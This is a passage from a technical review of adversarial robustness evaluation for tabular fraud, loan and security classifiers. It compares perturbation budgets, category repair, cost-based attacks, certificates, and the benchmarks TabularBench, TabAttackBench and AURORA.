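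A mask can therefore affect feasibility as well as mutability, and its results are reliable only if it freezes the right columns. Lending Club's columns have clear meanings, so Simonetto and colleagues could identify 19 that the lender controls. Many IEEE-CIS columns are opaque, so Zeng and colleagues used what they call a conservative mask. Freezing doubtful columns assumes a weaker attacker, which makes the model look safer. If a fraudster can influence a frozen column indirectly, for example by making several small purchases first, 4.3 is too low. Running the attack with both a strict and a generous mask would show how much the result depends on the doubtful columns.

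### One-hot repair and the original category

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the repair step makes each one-hot block valid by setting its largest value to 1 and the others to 0. At a budget of 0.1, an attacker cannot use this step to switch from one category to another.

A Visa payment is stored as (1, 0, 0), with columns for Visa, Mastercard and other cards. After each step of the attack, the program clips every column to within 0.1 of its original value. The Visa column is then at least 0.9 and the others are at most 0.1, so the repair step, which picks the largest column, restores (1, 0, 0). The same happens after each of the ten steps, so the category never changes.

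For any budget ε, clipping leaves

original category ≥ 1 − ε, every other category ≤ ε

and the original category wins whenever 1 − ε > ε, that is, whenever ε is below 0.5. Above 0.5, any category can win:

| Budget | Example after clipping | After repair | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

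This is an inference from FraudBench's published formulas and order of steps, and it assumes the program leaves the one-hot columns as 0 and 1. An easy check is to count the attacked records whose category differs from the original. The count should be zero at ε = 0.1.

The repaired record in the last row is at a distance of 1 from the original, outside the budget of 0.6 that produced it. An evaluator who checks the distance again, as Simonetto and colleagues do, would reject it. With that check, an L-infinity budget must be at least 1 to allow a valid change of category, and a budget of 1 also lets every numeric feature move by a full standard deviation. Switching to Euclidean distance does not help much, because changing one category for another moves the record by √2, or about 1.41, and the main budget in the 2024 experiments was 0.5.

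For these blocks, repair has the same effect as a mask that freezes every category. On Sparkov, the unconstrained attack reduced the precision-recall score from 0.626 to 0.005. With the categories frozen, the score fell only to 0.440, so most of the damage came from payments with fractional states, purchase categories or genders. If those are Sparkov's only categorical columns, they account for 67 of its 75 encoded columns. On IEEE-CIS, freezing the categories barely changed the score, so nearly all the damage came through numerical columns.

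It also means that the 17.0 and 13.0 successes on Sparkov exclude an obvious tactic for a card thief, buying something from a different category. None of the rules tests this, not even the unmasked version of repair, which appears to let the attacker change every column.

### Changes in the ranking of models

Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared model families with Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. They tested a neural network, XGBoost and a combined model that averages their predictions with those of a logistic regression. The table gives precision-recall scores, with the best in each group in bold.

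| Dataset | Unconstrained: network | Unconstrained: XGBoost | Unconstrained: combined | Filtering: network | Filtering: XGBoost | Filtering: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| IEEE-CIS | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the network is best without a filter and worst with one, while XGBoost goes from last to first. On Lending Club, the best model changes from XGBoost to the combined model, though by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two swap places.

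A bank that chose its model from either half of the table could easily choose badly. The unconstrained scores include damage from impossible payments. The filtered scores for the network are within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so they mostly measure ordinary performance. The same is probably true of the other models. Under repair with a mask, the combined model scored 0.108 on Lending Club, 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov, so on the last two it did far worse than the network. Zeng and colleagues report no repair results for XGBoost, so it is still unknown which of the three models best withstands an attacker who submits valid records.

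### The anonymised card data

Most columns in the fourth dataset are principal components, which are weighted sums of the original columns. The bank keeps the weights secret to protect its customers. The version in the Fraud Dataset Benchmark, by Grover, Li and colleagues, has 28 columns, all numerical. An evaluator who chose datasets only by column type would consider this one ideal for an l-infinity budget.

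A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose a bank records the amount a of a payment and the number b of payments that day, both rescaled, and publishes only

p = 0.8a + 0.6b

q = −0.6a + 0.8b

If an attacker raises both p and q by 0.1, a rises by 0.02 and b by 0.14. If the attacker raises p and lowers q, a rises by 0.14 and b falls by 0.02. A budget of 0.1 on the published columns thus allows changes of up to 0.14 in the original ones, but only in certain combinations. The number of payments must be a whole number, but nobody can check this without the weights 0.8 and 0.6. A mask is also impossible without them, because changing only the amount changes both published columns.

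Zeng and colleagues cannot write validity rules for such data, so they keep the dataset as a control. The filter should have no effect without rules, and the attack lowered the precision-recall score from 0.683 to 0.598 whether or not the filter was used. This is a useful check that the filtering code does not itself alter the results. The benchmark records all the attacked payments as feasible, but this check doesn't show that they could exist.

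The dataset is also a weak test of robustness because sampling a tenth of it and holding out a fifth of that for testing leaves only about ten frauds in the test set. The score under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262 between runs, three times the fall in score that the test was meant to measure.

### The budget as a first stress test

Zeng and colleagues describe the 0.1 budget as a "first-order robustness stress test" and do not claim that it represents what fraud costs. They suggest that monetary budgets should replace or complement it. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) make a bolder claim for a similar budget in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked detectors of phishing sites and hostile network traffic, allowing each standardised feature to change independently by up to 0.3. They acknowledge that some of the resulting records could not exist, because the numbers of bytes and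 packets in a connection depend on each other, and therefore describe their measured robustness values as "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty".

The reasoning seems to be that a real attacker has fewer options than the simulated one, so a real attack must be at least as hard, which would make the values lower bounds on difficulty. This would be correct if every change available to a real attacker lay inside the ball, but category changes lie outside it.

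Suppose a detector catches ten frauds, and an unconstrained attack within the budget gets six of them past it, so robust accuracy on these frauds is 40%. If five of the six altered payments are impossible and the fraudsters cannot change anything else, the detector still catches nine of the ten. If all six are possible and the other four fraudsters can escape by choosing a different kind of shop, it catches none. The 40% score is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on how well the detector would do in practice.

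Restoring the categories in Sparkov raised the score from 0.005 to 0.440, so the error in one direction can be large. The phishing data may be another example. Rajhans and Khawarey describe its 48 features as having two or three values each, although a few evidently have more. After standardisation, the two values of a 0/1 column are at least two standard deviations apart, so a budget of 0.3 cannot turn one into the other. Yet XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3, was 36%, compared with 79% for a random forest. Some of this gap could come from XGBoost's split thresholds, which can send a stored 1 down the wrong branch after any decrease.

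A weak attack can cause the opposite error by making a model look more robust than it is. The same XGBoost model had an average accuracy of 98% under an attack that estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input. The attack failed because such changes rarely alter a tree's output.

Omitting category changes could cause an equally large error, but FraudBench has no experiment that measures it. Trying every purchase category, as in the direct test suggested for covtype, would give a first estimate.

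The budget is still useful for measuring how sensitive a model is to small changes in its numerical inputs, if the evaluator keeps categories fixed and repairs linked columns. On Lending Club, that sensitivity is a serious weakness, because a borrower can ask for a slightly different loan. The evaluator can report this sensitivity without claiming that the test bounds the risk of fraud.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

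Unrealistic attacks might still be useful for training, even if they are a poor measure of risk. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. They trained models on examples from each kind of attack, and the table gives the models' accuracy under the realistic attack.

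| Task | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Replaces words with synonyms | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | Replaces words with synonyms | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | Changes traffic within network rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | Alters working program files | 76% | 77% | 95% |

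The unrealistic text examples, which contained misspelt words, gave partial protection. The unrealistic botnet examples gave complete protection, although none satisfied the network rules. The unrealistic malware examples made almost no difference. Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not help with text or malware.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the directions in which the attacks move a record. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was about 0.9 or higher for text and botnets but only 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model that learned to resist the impossible version of that change could also resist the possible one.

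One of the malware attacks produced only records that satisfied all the written feature rules, but training on them left accuracy at 76%, so validity alone was not enough. Those records still did not match the changes the realistic attack made to actual files. The malware comparison has a weakness, however, because the detector was a random forest and the researchers had to generate the gradient-based examples on a separate neural network. Those examples may have suited the forest badly.

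The results for loans are also mixed. Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of network on ordinary gradient attacks and tested them with an attack that respects the Lending Club rules. They attacked only loans that the borrowers had failed to repay. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 63% for one network, but only from 2% to 10% for another. After this training, a third network recognised none of the bad loans, even without an attack.

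In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues trained the neural network on CAPGD examples with a budget of 0.1 and tested it with repair and a mask. Its precision-recall score rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The training made the network more robust to small numerical changes, but by the one-hot argument, the test attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov never changed a category. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the training would protect against a thief who switches to another kind of purchase only if that switch moves the record in a similar direction. The experiment did not test whether it does.

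## Budgets that count changed categories or the attacker's costs

An l-infinity budget large enough to let a card thief buy from a different category of shop also lets every numerical feature move by a full unit. Evaluators can avoid this by limiting how many features an attacker changes. They can also assign a cost to each change and limit the total cost, an approach Zeng and colleagues also favour for fraud data.

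### Counting changed features

The Hamming distance between two records, also called the l0 distance, is the number of features in which they differ. It treats any two categories of a feature as equally far apart, so renumbering the categories doesn't change the distance. The evaluator should count changes in the original columns, because switching one category changes two one-hot columns.

If a table has n features with m possible values each, the number of records exactly k changes away from a given one is

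records = (ways to choose k of the n features) × (m − 1)ᵏ

For 10 features with five values each, this gives:

| Changes allowed | Records exactly that far away | Records within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 720 | 760 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 8,440 |

A program can run almost any model on 760 records in moments. If none of them changes the prediction, that proves the original record robust to any two changes, without a special verifier. But with 100 such features and five changes, there are about 77 billion records, so the evaluator can check only some of them.

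*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) does this with a greedy search that needs only the model's output scores. Each round tries every value of every unselected feature in combination with the features selected earlier, then keeps the feature that most raises the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one. The search stops when the prediction changes or the budget runs out. In the small example, two rounds take 50 + 90 = 140 queries instead of 760.

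The search can miss attacks that require a combination of changes. Suppose a fraud model clears a payment only if the card type and the device both change, and neither change alone affects the model's score. The search has no basis for selecting either feature in the first round. If it selects a third feature instead, a budget of two leaves only one more change, and the attack still needs two.

For models whose output is differentiable and has a bounded slope, Orsini and colleagues prove a limit on how far the greedy result can fall short of the best attack. The limit depends on how well the effects of single changes predict their joint effect. In the example above, the single effects do not predict the joint effect at all, so the limit guarantees nothing. The proof does not cover decision trees, because their output jumps at each threshold.

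They tested AdvCat on two fake-news datasets and two sets of security logs. The table shows one model for each dataset, with its accuracy under the greedy search and under a search that tries far fewer combinations.

| Dataset | What the attack may change | No attack | Greedy search | Cheaper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet (news articles) | 35% of sentences | 82% | 13% | 19% |
| LIAR (short political statements) | 10% of words | 61% | 20% | 33% |
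| HDFS (server logs) | 5 of 10 entries | 99% | 0% | 36% |
| IPS (intrusion-prevention logs) | 5 of 10 entries | 95% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In the log datasets, the model predicts the next entry and counts as correct if the real one is among its top nine guesses. A budget that lets the attacker replace half of the entries the model sees is large, and AdvCat does not require rules about which logs a server could produce, although evaluators can add them. The result in the HDFS row also depends heavily on the search, since an evaluator who ran only the one that needs less computation would have reported 36% instead of zero.

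### Certificates from noisy copies

When there are too many combinations to check, randomised smoothing can still give a guarantee. The evaluator makes many copies of a record, changes features at random in each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority vote. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the majority must be for the result to stay the same when an attacker changes a given number of features.

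Suppose every feature is a yes or a no, and each noisy copy keeps a feature's value with a probability of 0.8. If an attacker flips one feature, the share of copies in which that feature differs from its original value rises from 20% to 80%. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from those copies, so the share of wrong votes rises by a factor of four. If that share was below 12.5% before the attack, it remains below half, and the majority vote is still correct. Flipping two features can raise the share by a factor of 16, so it must start below about 3% to guarantee a correct majority.

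The certificate covers every possible change to that number of features, but it applies to the majority vote, not to the original model. A bank that certifies the vote and then deploys the original model has no guarantee. The certificate is also statistical, because the evaluator estimates the vote from a sample. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 copies per record and a confidence level of 99.9%.

They compared their certificates with an exhaustive search on MNIST digits with pixels reduced to black or white. For one changed pixel, they certified 92.1% of the digits, while the search found that 95.4% were robust. For two, they certified only 77.4%, although 92.6% were robust. The certificate is conservative because it must hold for any classifier with the same share of votes. On a table with ten columns, exhaustive search is exact and usually fast enough to make a certificate unnecessary.

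*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) improves the method for data that consist mostly of zeros, such as records of which words appear in a document. Flipping every entry at the same rate would add far too many words, so the paper uses one rate for ones and a much lower rate for zeros. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers, equal rates certified an average of 2.0 changes to the papers' attributes, while separate rates certified 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions.

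Their method also handles features with more than two categories, and the computation needed for the certificate does not grow with the number of features or categories. For a table like covtype, an evaluator should use this version on the original columns, because adding noise to the one-hot columns separately would create squares with two soil types or none.

### How few changes a mixed table needs

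Mathov and colleagues counted changed features when attacking models trained on tables that mix numbers and categories. They trained a neural network to stand in for the target model. Their attack picks the changeable feature with the most influence on the network's prediction, alters it, and moves the result to a permitted value. It then alters more features until the prediction changes. They attacked 500 records from each of three datasets.

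| Dataset | Columns | Columns open to change | Successful attacks | Average features changed | Of these, categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit (loans) | 52 | 30 | 98.2% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Intensive care (survival) | 126 | 45 | 94.4% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Airbnb (prices) | 157 | 109 | 99.8% | 5.3 | 4.3 |

They conclude that models on mixed tables are as easy to attack as models on images. The experiments don't fully support this, because they include no image model for comparison and cap the number of changes only at the number of changeable columns. The success rates are also for the stand-in network. Only 14% to 38% of the altered records fooled the tree models as well, or 30% to 61% when the attack chose features by their importance to the tree.

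The averages still show that a few category changes were often enough for an attack to succeed, which counts against dropping categorical datasets altogether. An l-infinity budget has no meaning for categories, but excluding the datasets for that reason leaves a serious weakness unmeasured. Counting changed features would reveal it on the same data.

A count of changed columns doesn't measure the size of a numerical change, so raising an income by one dollar or by a million counts as one change. It also doesn't account for how hard each change is to make.

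### Pricing each change

In 2022, Kireev and colleagues replaced distance with money. If c(a → b) is the cost of changing one feature from a to b, the cost of an altered record is the sum over all its features, and the attacker can afford it if

c₁(a₁ → b₁) + c₂(a₂ → b₂) + … + cₙ(aₙ → bₙ) ≤ B

where B is the total budget. The cost of a change can differ from the cost of reversing it.

For the IEEE-CIS online payments, they assume that a fraudster can disguise the type of device for $0.10, register a new email address for $0.20 and buy a stolen card of another type for $20. Suppose that each attack in this table would get a fraudulent payment past the detector:

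| Attack | Categories changed | Cost | Profit on a $15 payment | Profit on a $200 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 1 | $0.10 | $14.90 | $199.90 |
| New card | 1 | $20.00 | −$5.00 | $180.00 |
| New device and email | 2 | $0.30 | $14.70 | $199.70 |

The new device and the new card have the same Hamming distance, but the card costs 200 times as much. A limit of one changed category allows the $20 card and forbids the 30-cent combination. A budget of $1 does the opposite. The l-infinity norm can't distinguish the three changes, since each has size 1 on one-hot data.

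The last two columns show why Kireev and colleagues also define a budget based on profit. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ from a payment worth g will spend up to g − τ, so each record has its own budget.

The attack searches through valid records one change at a time, giving priority to changes that move the model's score most per dollar. With a $10 budget, it fooled the IEEE-CIS detectors on 45% of the payments they had classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. With a $30 budget, the average was 57%. Only the larger budget covers a new card.

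They also measured the accuracy of a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. Such a model is immune to these attacks, so any other defence has to beat its accuracy to be useful. On a dataset of Twitter bots, ignoring these features reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so no other defence was worth building. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on Home Credit.

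### Training against affordable changes

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) give each categorical feature a cost matrix with one entry for every possible switch between categories. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, a Yahoo email address costs $0.12 and an EarthLink address costs $50, because EarthLink requires an internet subscription. Addresses that no new user can register have an infinite cost.

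Finding a valid attack takes the search 1 to 10 seconds per record, which is too slow for training. They therefore relax the problem by letting a feature be a mixture of categories, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If a feature starts in category j, the cost of a mixture is

cost = w₁ × c(j → 1) + w₂ × c(j → 2) + … + w_K × c(j → K)

where w₁ to w_K are the weights and staying in category j is free. With a budget of $10 and a card price of $20, an attacker can buy half a switch from Visa to Mastercard, stored as (0.5, 0.5, 0). No such card exists, but standard gradient methods can search these mixtures quickly. The final test uses only valid categories, so impossible cards affect the training and not the score.

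The 2022 version used a looser relaxation that assigned every switch the cost of the cheapest one. An EarthLink address would have cost as little as a Yahoo address, so the model would have learned not to rely on either. With the full matrix, the network can still use expensive addresses as a sign of a legitimate payment. The full-matrix version was more accurate than the 2022 version in every comparison, with and without an attack.

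Trees can't use this training directly, so Kireev and colleagues start with a neural network whose first layer turns each category into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They train the embeddings to withstand affordable attacks, merge categories whose embeddings are nearly the same, and then train ordinary trees on the merged data. If two email providers are merged, switching between them doesn't change the tree's prediction.

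They tested both methods on balanced versions of three datasets: IEEE-CIS, the Bank Account Fraud applications and a set of simulated card purchases called Credit. In Bank Account Fraud, a false address costs about $1 and a fake payslip $10. In Credit, buying from another city costs $0.10 per kilometre of travel. The attackers try only to make frauds look legitimate.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: attack | Robust method: no attack | Robust method: attack |
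|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Neural network | 79.0% | 40.1% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | Neural network | 75.5% | 48.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Bank Account Fraud, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Credit, $100 | Neural network | 83.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| Credit, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 66.7% |

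Half the records are legitimate and not under attack, so an accuracy near 40% may mean that the model caught almost no fraud. A forest trained with Chen and colleagues' l-infinity method was also unaffected by the attack, scoring 69.0% on IEEE-CIS with or without it. However, it was 12 points less accurate than the forest with robust embeddings.

Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many fraudsters attack. Based on the figures in the table, the robust forest on IEEE-CIS is more accurate overall if more than about 7% of frauds involve such an attack. For the robust network on Credit, the threshold is about 84%.

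Kireev and colleagues chose these datasets because the features and the task have a financial meaning, and because the tables are large enough to train neural networks. They criticise earlier work for using breast-cancer data, because patients have no reason to fool the classifier and no plausible way to alter the images. That is a good reason to exclude such data from a test against fraudsters, but not from a test of measurement errors, which occur without an attacker.

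### Guessed prices

All these results depend on prices that the researchers estimated. Some come from online shops and illegal marketplaces, but others are assumed, such as $1,000 for a false diploma in the Home Credit data. The two papers also use different prices for IEEE-CIS, where a new email address costs $0.20 in one and $0.12 or more in the other.

Kireev and colleagues reply that an l-infinity budget also requires judging what the attacker can do. They add that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attack at a low price also resists it at a higher one. This is correct, but setting the bound too low can reduce accuracy. When they trained IEEE-CIS models against a budget of $30, accuracy fell so far that ignoring the changeable features was the better choice. They name the reliance on correct costs and budgets as their main limitation,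 and the 2023 paper treats the effect of a wrong cost model as out of scope.

Small errors may matter less than this suggests, because a wrong estimate changes the result only if it moves an attack's cost from one side of the budget to the other. With the 2022 prices for IEEE-CIS, every budget from $0.30 to just under $20 allows the same valid attacks: a new device, a new email address or both. In the 2023 tests, the $10 budget excludes all card changes, so a fall in the price of stolen cards from $20 to $9 could lower the forest's score of 81.0%.

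Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows how the results change if every estimated cost is wrong by the same factor, because doubling every cost has the same effect as halving the budget. Errors in relative costs need a separate test, in which the evaluator varies one uncertain cost at a time.

### Changed labels

Changing a single category can make the original label wrong. Kireev and colleagues count any feasible and affordable attack as a threat, which does not exclude such changes. This definition is doubtful for some changes in the Home Credit data, where they set a cost of $1,000 for changing education or family status, whether the applicant forges a document or the change is real. A forged diploma doesn't change the borrower's ability to repay, but a real one might improve it, and the model would then be right to change its prediction.

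Mathov and colleagues' definitions require an altered record to be plausible for its original class, but their program checks only that each value is possible on its own. In the intensive-care data, some successful attacks may therefore describe a different patient, with a different chance of survival. Counting the changes or adding up their costs to the attacker does not solve this problem. Someone who knows the data has to decide which changes represent an error or a falsehood and which represent a different case.

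### Scores under different budgets

Robust accuracy at five changed log entries, at $10 and at ε = 0.1 are three different measures, so their average has no clear meaning. Stating every budget in dollars does not fully solve the problem. The forests with robust embeddings scored 81.0%, 65.8% and 66.7% against attackers with $10, $1 and $100 to spend, respectively, for an average of 71.2%. The same models would have a different average under other budgets.

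Some benchmarks combine numerical and categorical changes into a single distance, but their designers must still decide how much numerical change equals one switch of category. To compare models across datasets, an evaluator can rank them within each dataset, under a budget that suits that dataset, and report how often each model comes first. The evaluator should also report the individual scores beside the ranking, each with its budget and the changes that budget allows.

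## TabularBench, TabAttackBench and AURORA: which datasets and which examples count

Three recent benchmarks differ widely in which tables they use and which altered records they count against a model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses only tables with known validity rules and counts only valid records. *TabAttackBench* (He and colleagues) accepts almost any table of manageable width and counts every altered record that the model misclassifies. *AURORA* (Silva and colleagues) lets users supply any table, but gives less weight to attacks whose records are invalid or far from the originals.

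### Admission rules

To qualify for TabularBench, a dataset must be public, come from a real application rather than a simulation, and have two classes, clearly defined features, and constraints between those features. After an extensive review, Simonetto and colleagues found only five such datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Rules between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (Lending Club) | Predict loan defaults | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
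| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WIDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | Detect hostile Windows programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

LCLD has amounts, rates and categories, and its 28 features become 47 after one-hot encoding. The other datasets contain mostly measurements and counts, such as the length of a web address or the number of packets sent through a port.

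These criteria would exclude several datasets discussed earlier. Covtype has seven classes, Sparkov's payments are simulated, and the card dataset's columns are anonymised, so nobody outside the bank knows what they mean. The diabetes table would probably be excluded too, because no formula links its eight columns. The small number of columns would not be a reason to exclude it.

For TabAttackBench, He and colleagues require classification data that represent real situations and have at most 5,000 columns after one-hot encoding, a limit that keeps the computation manageable. It would exclude TabularBench's malware data. Three of their 11 datasets mix numbers and categories:

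| Dataset | Numerical features | Categorical features | Columns after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 8 | 105 |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 8 | 8 | 58 |
| Electricity | 7 | 1 | 14 |

The other eight are entirely numerical: MiniBooNE (50 features), the diagnostic breast-cancer data (30), Higgs (28), jm1 (21), house_16H (16), red and white wine (11 each) and phoneme (5).

Neither benchmark sets a minimum number of features or excludes categorical data from its norm-based scores. Cascioli and colleagues apply their 25-feature cutoff to a speed comparison, but one of their reasons for it, that the l-infinity norm is not meaningful on fully categorical data, would apply equally to a robustness benchmark.

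### How TabularBench's attack treats categories

TabularBench uses the Constrained Adaptive Attack, in which Simonetto and colleagues combine their gradient attack, CAPGD, with an older genetic search. CAPGD, which FraudBench also uses, runs first. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. It subtracts a penalty for every broken rule. For example, if a loan has more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is the size of the excess.

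The genetic search runs where CAPGD fails. It keeps a population of altered records, recombines them over 100 generations, and favours those that are misclassified, stay close to the original and break few rules. An altered record counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it, it satisfies every rule and it lies within the budget. Running CAPGD first makes the combined attack up to five times as fast as the genetic search alone.

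The rules specify the type of each feature, so every category must end up as a valid one. Simonetto and colleagues use Euclidean distance with a budget of 0.5, and consider this norm suitable for both numbers and categories. If the program measures the distance on one-hot columns, however, switching k categories moves a record by

distance = √(2k)

Budgets of 0.5 and 1 are then too small for even one switch, while a budget of 5 allows up to 12 at once. Simonetto and colleagues tested all three budgets. These are the robust accuracies on LCLD for three of their five neural networks:

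| Network | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| STG | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |

True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains every record in the smaller one. The higher scores at ε = 5 therefore mean that the attack missed adversarial examples. A budget large enough to allow category changes may also make the search less reliable, at least on this dataset.

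### How the rules change the scores

Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignore the rules between features, but counted every invalid record as a failed attack. The table gives accuracy on the LCLD loans that borrowers did not repay, because TabularBench attacks only the class that matters most in each dataset.

| Network | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack respects the rules |
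|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |

The attack that ignores the rules had no measurable effect, so models rank the same under it as they do by ordinary accuracy. STG, which learns to switch off some features, ranks last under that attack but first by a wide margin under the attack that follows the rules.

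Simonetto and colleagues conclude that evaluators overestimate robustness when they ignore the rules for valid records. This is true under their scoring, but evaluators can also underestimate robustness if they count invalid records as successful attacks. FraudBench's unconstrained test counts them this way, and it made some models look much weaker than they were against valid records.

A model can also score high under the rules because the search was too weak. On CTU, the RLN network's accuracy was 94% after 100 generations of the genetic search, but Simonetto and colleagues found that it fell to 24% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. VIME's fell from 41% to 0.2%, while TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%. CTU has 360 rules, two of which involve 90 features each, and an attack has to satisfy all of them. TabularBench's requirement that datasets have rules between features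 therefore selects data on which it is harder to tell whether a model is robust or the search was too short.

The malware data show that a very wide table can also be uninformative. Every network kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, whether or not it had been trained against attacks. The attack also took 16 to 67 minutes per 1,000 records, depending on the network. Simonetto and colleagues left the dataset out of their later experiments but recommend it for testing stronger attacks.

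Because the scores cover only one class, a model that always predicts that class gets a perfect score. On WIDS, a TabNet model trained with additional synthetic patients put every patient in the critical class. Its robust accuracy was 100%, although only 9% of its predictions were correct. The constant model for the diabetes data was robust for the same reason. TabularBench covers more than 200 models, and its main figures leave out those that collapsed in this way. Readers of the full results also need to check precision or overall accuracy.

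### A feature limit set by the model

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests the second version of TabPFN and a similar pretrained network, TabICL. Neither model can handle more than 500 features, so the study excludes CTU and Malware, leaving three of TabularBench's datasets. The table gives accuracy on the critical class before and after the combined attack, with a budget of 0.5.

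| Dataset | TabPFN | TabICL | STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 59.7% → 9.0% | 59.6% → 10.2% | 66.0% → 52.6% |
| URL | 97.1% → 25.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 93.3% → 56.9% |
| WIDS | 70.7% → 30.8% | 75.5% → 30.5% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The genetic search made a large difference here. Under CAPGD alone, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy on URL and would have looked like the most robust of the nine models in the study.

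Excluding datasets that a model cannot process is reasonable, but it removes the dataset with the most rules from the comparison. The models' limits also affect the remaining results, because Djilani and colleagues could give TabPFN and TabICL only 10,000 labelled records, less than 1% of LCLD, while the other models had the full training set. More records might not have helped, since TabPFN's robust accuracy on LCLD fell sharply as the number rose towards 10,000.

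### TabAttackBench's measures of a noticeable change

TabAttackBench tests five attacks on logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers. FGSM, PGD and BIM have an l-infinity budget. FGSM takes a single step, and BIM works like PGD but without the random start. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for adversarial examples at a small Euclidean distance from the original input. Random noise is a baseline.

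Any wrong prediction counts as a success, whether or not the altered record could exist. He and colleagues then use four measures to judge how noticeable the changes are:

- Proximity is the distance between the altered record and the original.
- Sparsity is the number of features that differ.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that are statistical outliers.
- Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change in a feature that rarely varies counts for more.

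Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. For a change δ and a covariance matrix V, it is

distance = √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)

Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.6 standard deviations gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.62, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 2.68. The Euclidean distance is 0.85 in both cases. The outlier threshold for two features at the 5% level is 2.45, so only the second record is an outlier.

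The one-hot columns for a categorical feature always add up to 1, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, and any measure that uses the inverse depends on what the software substitutes for it. Simonetto and colleagues point out that researchers have not checked the proposed measures for tables against human judgement, so there is also no evidence that an analyst would notice the records these measures flag.

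### Mixed and numerical datasets

On the numerical datasets, the three l-infinity attacks usually had almost the same success rates, so the single-step attack was often as good as the slower ones. Among the datasets with categorical features, the l-infinity attacks clearly beat the two Euclidean ones on Adult and COMPAS, while nearly every attack succeeded on Electricity, which has only one categorical feature.

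The l-infinity attacks were also easier to detect. Almost all the records they altered on Adult and COMPAS were outliers, compared with 14% to 34% for Carlini–Wagner on Adult. But the rate was close to 100% on Higgs for most models, so categorical features are not the only cause of the outliers.

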